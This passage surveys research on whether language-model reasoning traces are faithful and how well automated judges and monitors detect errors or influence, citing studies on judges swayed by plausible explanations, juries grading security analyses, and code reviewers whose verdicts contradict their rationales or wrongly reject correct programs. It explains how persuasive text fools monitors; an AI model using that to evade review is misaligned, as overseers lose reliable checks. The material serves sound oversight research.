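Fu and colleagues therefore report two scores, one based on the highest possible detection rate and one based on the lowest. Both generally rose after training, but for Qwen3.5-4B on logic questions with a planted answer, one method raised the first score by 12.45 points and lowered the second by 6.22. This can happen even if the monitor flags the same share of matching answers as before, because the highest possible rate rises and the lowest falls when the cue changes fewer answers after training.

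## Rationales read by automated reviewers

Many rationales are read only by other language models, which use them to grade answers, review code or look for misbehaviour. Researchers build these rationales into larger systems, assuming they show how a model reached its answer.

### How much rests on rationales

Barez and colleagues estimated how often researchers make this assumption. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chains of thought in the abstract and were at least eight pages long. They sorted the papers into five levels:

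- Level 0: the paper doesn't claim that reasoning traces make a model interpretable.
- Level 1: it makes the claim only in passing, for example as an adjective in the abstract.
- Level 2: it shows traces to people as explanations, but nothing else in the paper depends on them.
- Level 3: its method depends on traces being faithful, as when researchers diagnose a model's errors by reading them.
- Level 4: a safety argument or a case for deploying the system depends on it.

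Barez and colleagues separated levels 1 and 2 from levels 3 and 4 by asking which of a paper's claims would become false if someone proved that traces don't reflect the model's computation. By this standard, 217 papers relied on traces being faithful, 186 at level 3 and 31 at level 4. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35) and autonomous robotics (14 of 37). In an earlier version, from July 2025, they put the overall share at about 25%.

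The language model GPT-4o sorted the papers after reading up to 12,000 characters of excerpts from each, including the abstract and the sentences around words such as "interpretability". A person then classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o had put ten of these at level 3 or 4 when the person had not. At its overall rate, it would have put about 22 of the 100 at those levels, so nearly half of its level 3 and 4 labels may be wrong. The true share of papers at those levels could be closer to 12%, unless GPT-4o also missed many. Barez and colleagues report 80% agreement with the human labels, but they count labels one level apart as agreeing, even when one is level 2 and the other level 3.

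Most of the disputed papers used traces inside a method, for example to decide which outputs to reward in training, without claiming that the traces explained anything. Such a method might work even if the traces were unfaithful, so the human labels seem more accurate. The figures for medicine and robotics may be more reliable because the researchers checked those papers further, partly by hand, but these figures are based on few papers.

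### Whether automated readers are harder to persuade

Explanations make people accept more answers, including wrong ones. An automated reader doesn't get tired or short of time, so it might be less easily swayed. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* by having 14 models judge the same answers with and without explanations. The answers were to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans.

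| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Justification written afterwards | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer. To find out whether the judges also got better at telling right from wrong, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

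d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

W is the share of wrong answers rejected, and R is the share of right answers rejected. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means it is more willing to accept answers. In the table's averages, c falls from −0.46 to −0.84 when a justification is added, while d′ rises only from 0.54 to 0.61. When Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge separately, the fall in c was clear, but the change in d′ could have been chance.

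The judges were reacting to more than the presence of extra text. Generic text unrelated to the question made them slightly more likely to reject an answer, and reasoning copied from a different question made them much more likely to. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the effect either, because persuasive arguments still reduced the judges' rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77% on easy questions that they answered correctly 93% of the time.

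The effect was largest in the eight open models, which rejected about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers when they saw explanations. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more. Neither was the best at answering the questions, so general ability doesn't fully explain their resistance. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) found a similar division among judges of written answers. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges got some useful information from the reasoning, but it still sometimes misled them.

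### A jury that had the reference answer

A judge might do better if it were given the right answer. Li and colleagues, whose paper distinguished raw traces from summaries and activations, tested this on computer security. Three models analysed pieces of code and reported whether each contained a vulnerability, what type it was and whether an attacker could exploit it. A jury of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1 received the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer. The jurors voted on whether the analysis matched the reference on each of the three points, and a fixed rule turned the votes into a grade of correct, partially correct or incorrect.

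For a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the jury gave the same grade as a human reviewer 42% of the time. Grading every analysis "correct" would have matched the reviewer 53% of the time. The jury also did worse than this baseline for the other two models. Across all three models, the human reviewer graded 34 analyses incorrect, and the jury graded only four of those incorrect.

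That last figure makes the jury look worse than it was. It graded 27 of the other 30 partially correct and only three correct, so it usually detected errors but underestimated their severity. When Li and colleagues scored the jury only on separating correct analyses from all others, it beat the baseline for every model, though the margins could be due to chance. They had also deliberately chosen a test set with many cases the monitor got wrong.

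One of the three analyses that passed as correct concerned a C program that joins two copies of a string. C marks the end of a string with a null character. According to the model's analysis, a null character in the middle of the string would make the program underestimate its length, reserve too little memory and write past the end. But the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the first null character, so if one is placed after "ab" in "abcd", the program counts two characters and copies only those two. It reserves 2n + 1 bytes for a string of length n, enough for both copies and the final null. All three jurors accepted the analysis, while two human reviewers rejected it.

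The grading scheme may have contributed to this mistake. The jury's three questions don't cover whether the mechanism in the analysis is real, so an analysis could give a false reason and still match the reference on every point. Li and colleagues also tried a stricter scheme, which required quotations from the code to support each condition for a vulnerability. Under that scheme the jury graded almost nothing correct, so it rejected sound analyses too.

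Unfaithful traces can't explain the jury's errors. Comparing an analysis with a reference answer doesn't require knowing how the model produced it, and a second human expert given the same material agreed moderately with the first reviewer (a kappa of 0.56, against about 0.15 for the jury). Better juries may close this gap. A jury of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google beat the baseline at separating correct analyses from the rest, although Google's model often failed to return a usable vote.

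### A monitor that did not need the reasoning

In their other case study, Li and colleagues gave the distilled DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a note saying that a Stanford professor believed a wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4, acting as a monitor, received the question, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer, and judged whether the note had influenced the model's answer. It was right in all 22 cases, though this result is hard to interpret.

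The model gave the professor's wrong option in the 11 cases where the note had changed its answer, and the correct option in the other 11. Anyone who compared the model's answers with the answer key would therefore also have scored 22 out of 22 without reading the reasoning.

The score also doesn't show whether the traces were faithful. About 73% of the traces in the selected set mentioned the professor, but a mention doesn't prove that the note worked in the way the trace describes. Li and colleagues looked for the note's influence inside the network by copying activations from a run without the note into a run with it. They measured how much of the original preference for the correct answer came back:

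R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is the model's margin for the correct answer over the professor's. If the margin is 3 without the note, −1 with it and 1 after the copying, R is 0.5. They ran seven such tests, looking for places where the copying restored more of the margin in cases the note had changed than in cases it had not. Only one test found any, and that result disappeared in follow-up tests. The influence may be spread across the network, or the tests may have been too crude to find it.

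Yeadon, Juárez and Mackay (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, show that answer keys can also inflate monitors' scores on a larger set of problems. They used eight models as monitors to look for errors in 237 solutions to difficult physics questions. Giving the monitors the correct answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they caught by about 30 percentage points, but they caught no more of the solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. When the researchers presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, the share of solutions the monitors flagged was 66 points lower than with the real key and 39 points lower than with no key. Overseers most need monitors for questions that have no answer key, so scores obtained with a key may be of little use to them.

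### Four claims that need separate evidence

Li and colleagues argue that discussions of reasoning traces often run together four claims. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can an observer read the reasoning? | The developer discloses it |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation behind the answer? | Activations encode what the text states, and that encoding affects the output |
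| Behavioural monitorability | Can a given monitor detect a given behaviour? | The monitor beats a simple baseline on new cases |
| Mechanistic localizability | Does a compact part of the network control the behaviour? | Changing that part changes the behaviour predictably |

A paper that presents a coherent trace and calls its model interpretable has shown only that the reasoning is visible. In the security study, the jury could see the reasoning but couldn't grade it reliably. In the study of the professor's note, the monitor succeeded, but the study didn't prove faithfulness or localizability.

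The four claims are distinct but not independent. A monitor that relies on the trace works only if the trace is visible, and it can't detect an influence from a trace that omits it. Li and colleagues accept that their two case studies don't prove independence. Their evidence for faithfulness in the security study is also weak. Removing a pattern of activations linked to finding vulnerabilities changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random patterns changed between 5 and 11.

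They propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should mark each link it depends on as supported, unsupported or assumed. The links run from the model to the trace, from the trace to the answer, and from both to the monitor. In their example, a university audits a tutoring assistant for deference to authority. The evidence supports using the monitor to flag swayed answers on similar questions, but not showing students the trace as a record of how the assistant worked. Even the monitor's use is limited, because it had the correct answers when it was tested, and students will ask questions for which the university has none.

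### Verdicts that contradict their reasons

An automated reviewer usually writes its own rationale, which someone could check for signs of a mistake. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short programs met their written requirements. They used over 700 tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program.

Asking models for reasons changed their verdicts. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when asked only for a yes or no, 59% when also asked to explain, and 73% when asked to explain and propose a fix. The prompts asked for the verdict first, so the request had its effect before the model had written any reasons. The longest prompt asked for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no, which may have suggested that a no was expected. But asking only for a verdict and an explanation made Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral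 Small slightly less likely to reject correct programs from this set.

Jin and Chen then had GPT-4o check whether each rationale supported its verdict. It found 61 contradictions in its own reviews and 158 in Mistral's, about 2% and 5% of the reviews each model wrote with explanations. GPT-4o rejected a program while describing it as correct in 93% of its contradictions. Gemini usually made the opposite error, approving a program while pointing out defects in 88% of its 147 contradictions. That error is more dangerous if an automated system acts on the verdict alone.

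Contradictions between a rationale and its verdict are a useful warning but will reveal few errors. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for models that act as judges, reports that when a judge's verdict disagreed with human labels, human annotators could infer the wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from only 2%. An automated text-comparison program found the correct verdict in 14% of the same rationales, so automated checks may also report contradictions that people wouldn't see.

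A correct verdict can come with a wrong diagnosis too. When the models rightly rejected a faulty program, their rationales matched the type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks. These figures may understate how often the models diagnosed the bug correctly. In one example, a loop should have run until a number reached 0 but stopped at 12. The model identified the faulty condition and explained that the loop ended too early, but Jin and Chen count this as a mismatch because the model described the fault as missing logic rather than a wrong value.

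They also tested a remedy that doesn't depend on reading the rationale. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions and overturned the rejection if both passed the tests and behaved the same. On average, this reduced the share of correct programs rejected from 55% to 16% on the first set of tasks. But the remedy used the benchmark's own tests, and someone who has good tests could run the original program on them. The result therefore supports running code more than it supports asking a model to review it.

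### Using an interpretable model instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that people should avoid this problem by not using black boxes for important decisions. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be an equivalent model, making the black box unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and users don't know where. It can also lead people to accuse a model unfairly. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to defendants' COMPAS risk scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race.

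Her alternative to COMPAS is a model with three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Fewer inputs also mean fewer clerical errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

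Rudin thinks accurate interpretable models often exist because a limited dataset usually allows many models of similar accuracy, and a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one. She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

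Rudin's case is strongest for data in tables, such as a loan applicant's income and debts. A bank that uses a language model for such decisions should first check whether a short list of rules would do as well. If it would, the bank can use the rules instead, and nobody needs to test whether the language model's rationales are faithful. But no list of rules can summarise a contract or write a program, and Rudin's ban doesn't apply where no interpretable model performs equally well. Her reporting rule could still apply, because it would show how much accuracy the black box adds.

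An organisation can also give the language model less of the job. The model might read an applicant's letters and fill in a table, and the organisation would then apply published rules to the table to make the decision. The model could still misread a letter, but a person can check an income entry against the letter more easily than they can check a rationale against a network's computation.

Some researchers are trying to build language models that are interpretable by design. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first scores a set of concepts that people can understand, then makes its prediction from those scores. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, relying on these concepts often reduces accuracy because they leave out information the task needs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes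 Steerling, a model with more than 100,000 concepts. A longer list of concepts should lose less information, but it is harder to read, and Rudin notes that people can keep only about seven items in mind at once.

Barez and colleagues describe another approach, setting most of a network's weights to zero so that researchers can trace its computations more easily. Such a network has to be much larger to match an ordinary one's performance, which makes the approach impractical for current language models. They add that an interpretable network could still produce unfaithful reasoning, although researchers would have a better chance of finding the false steps.
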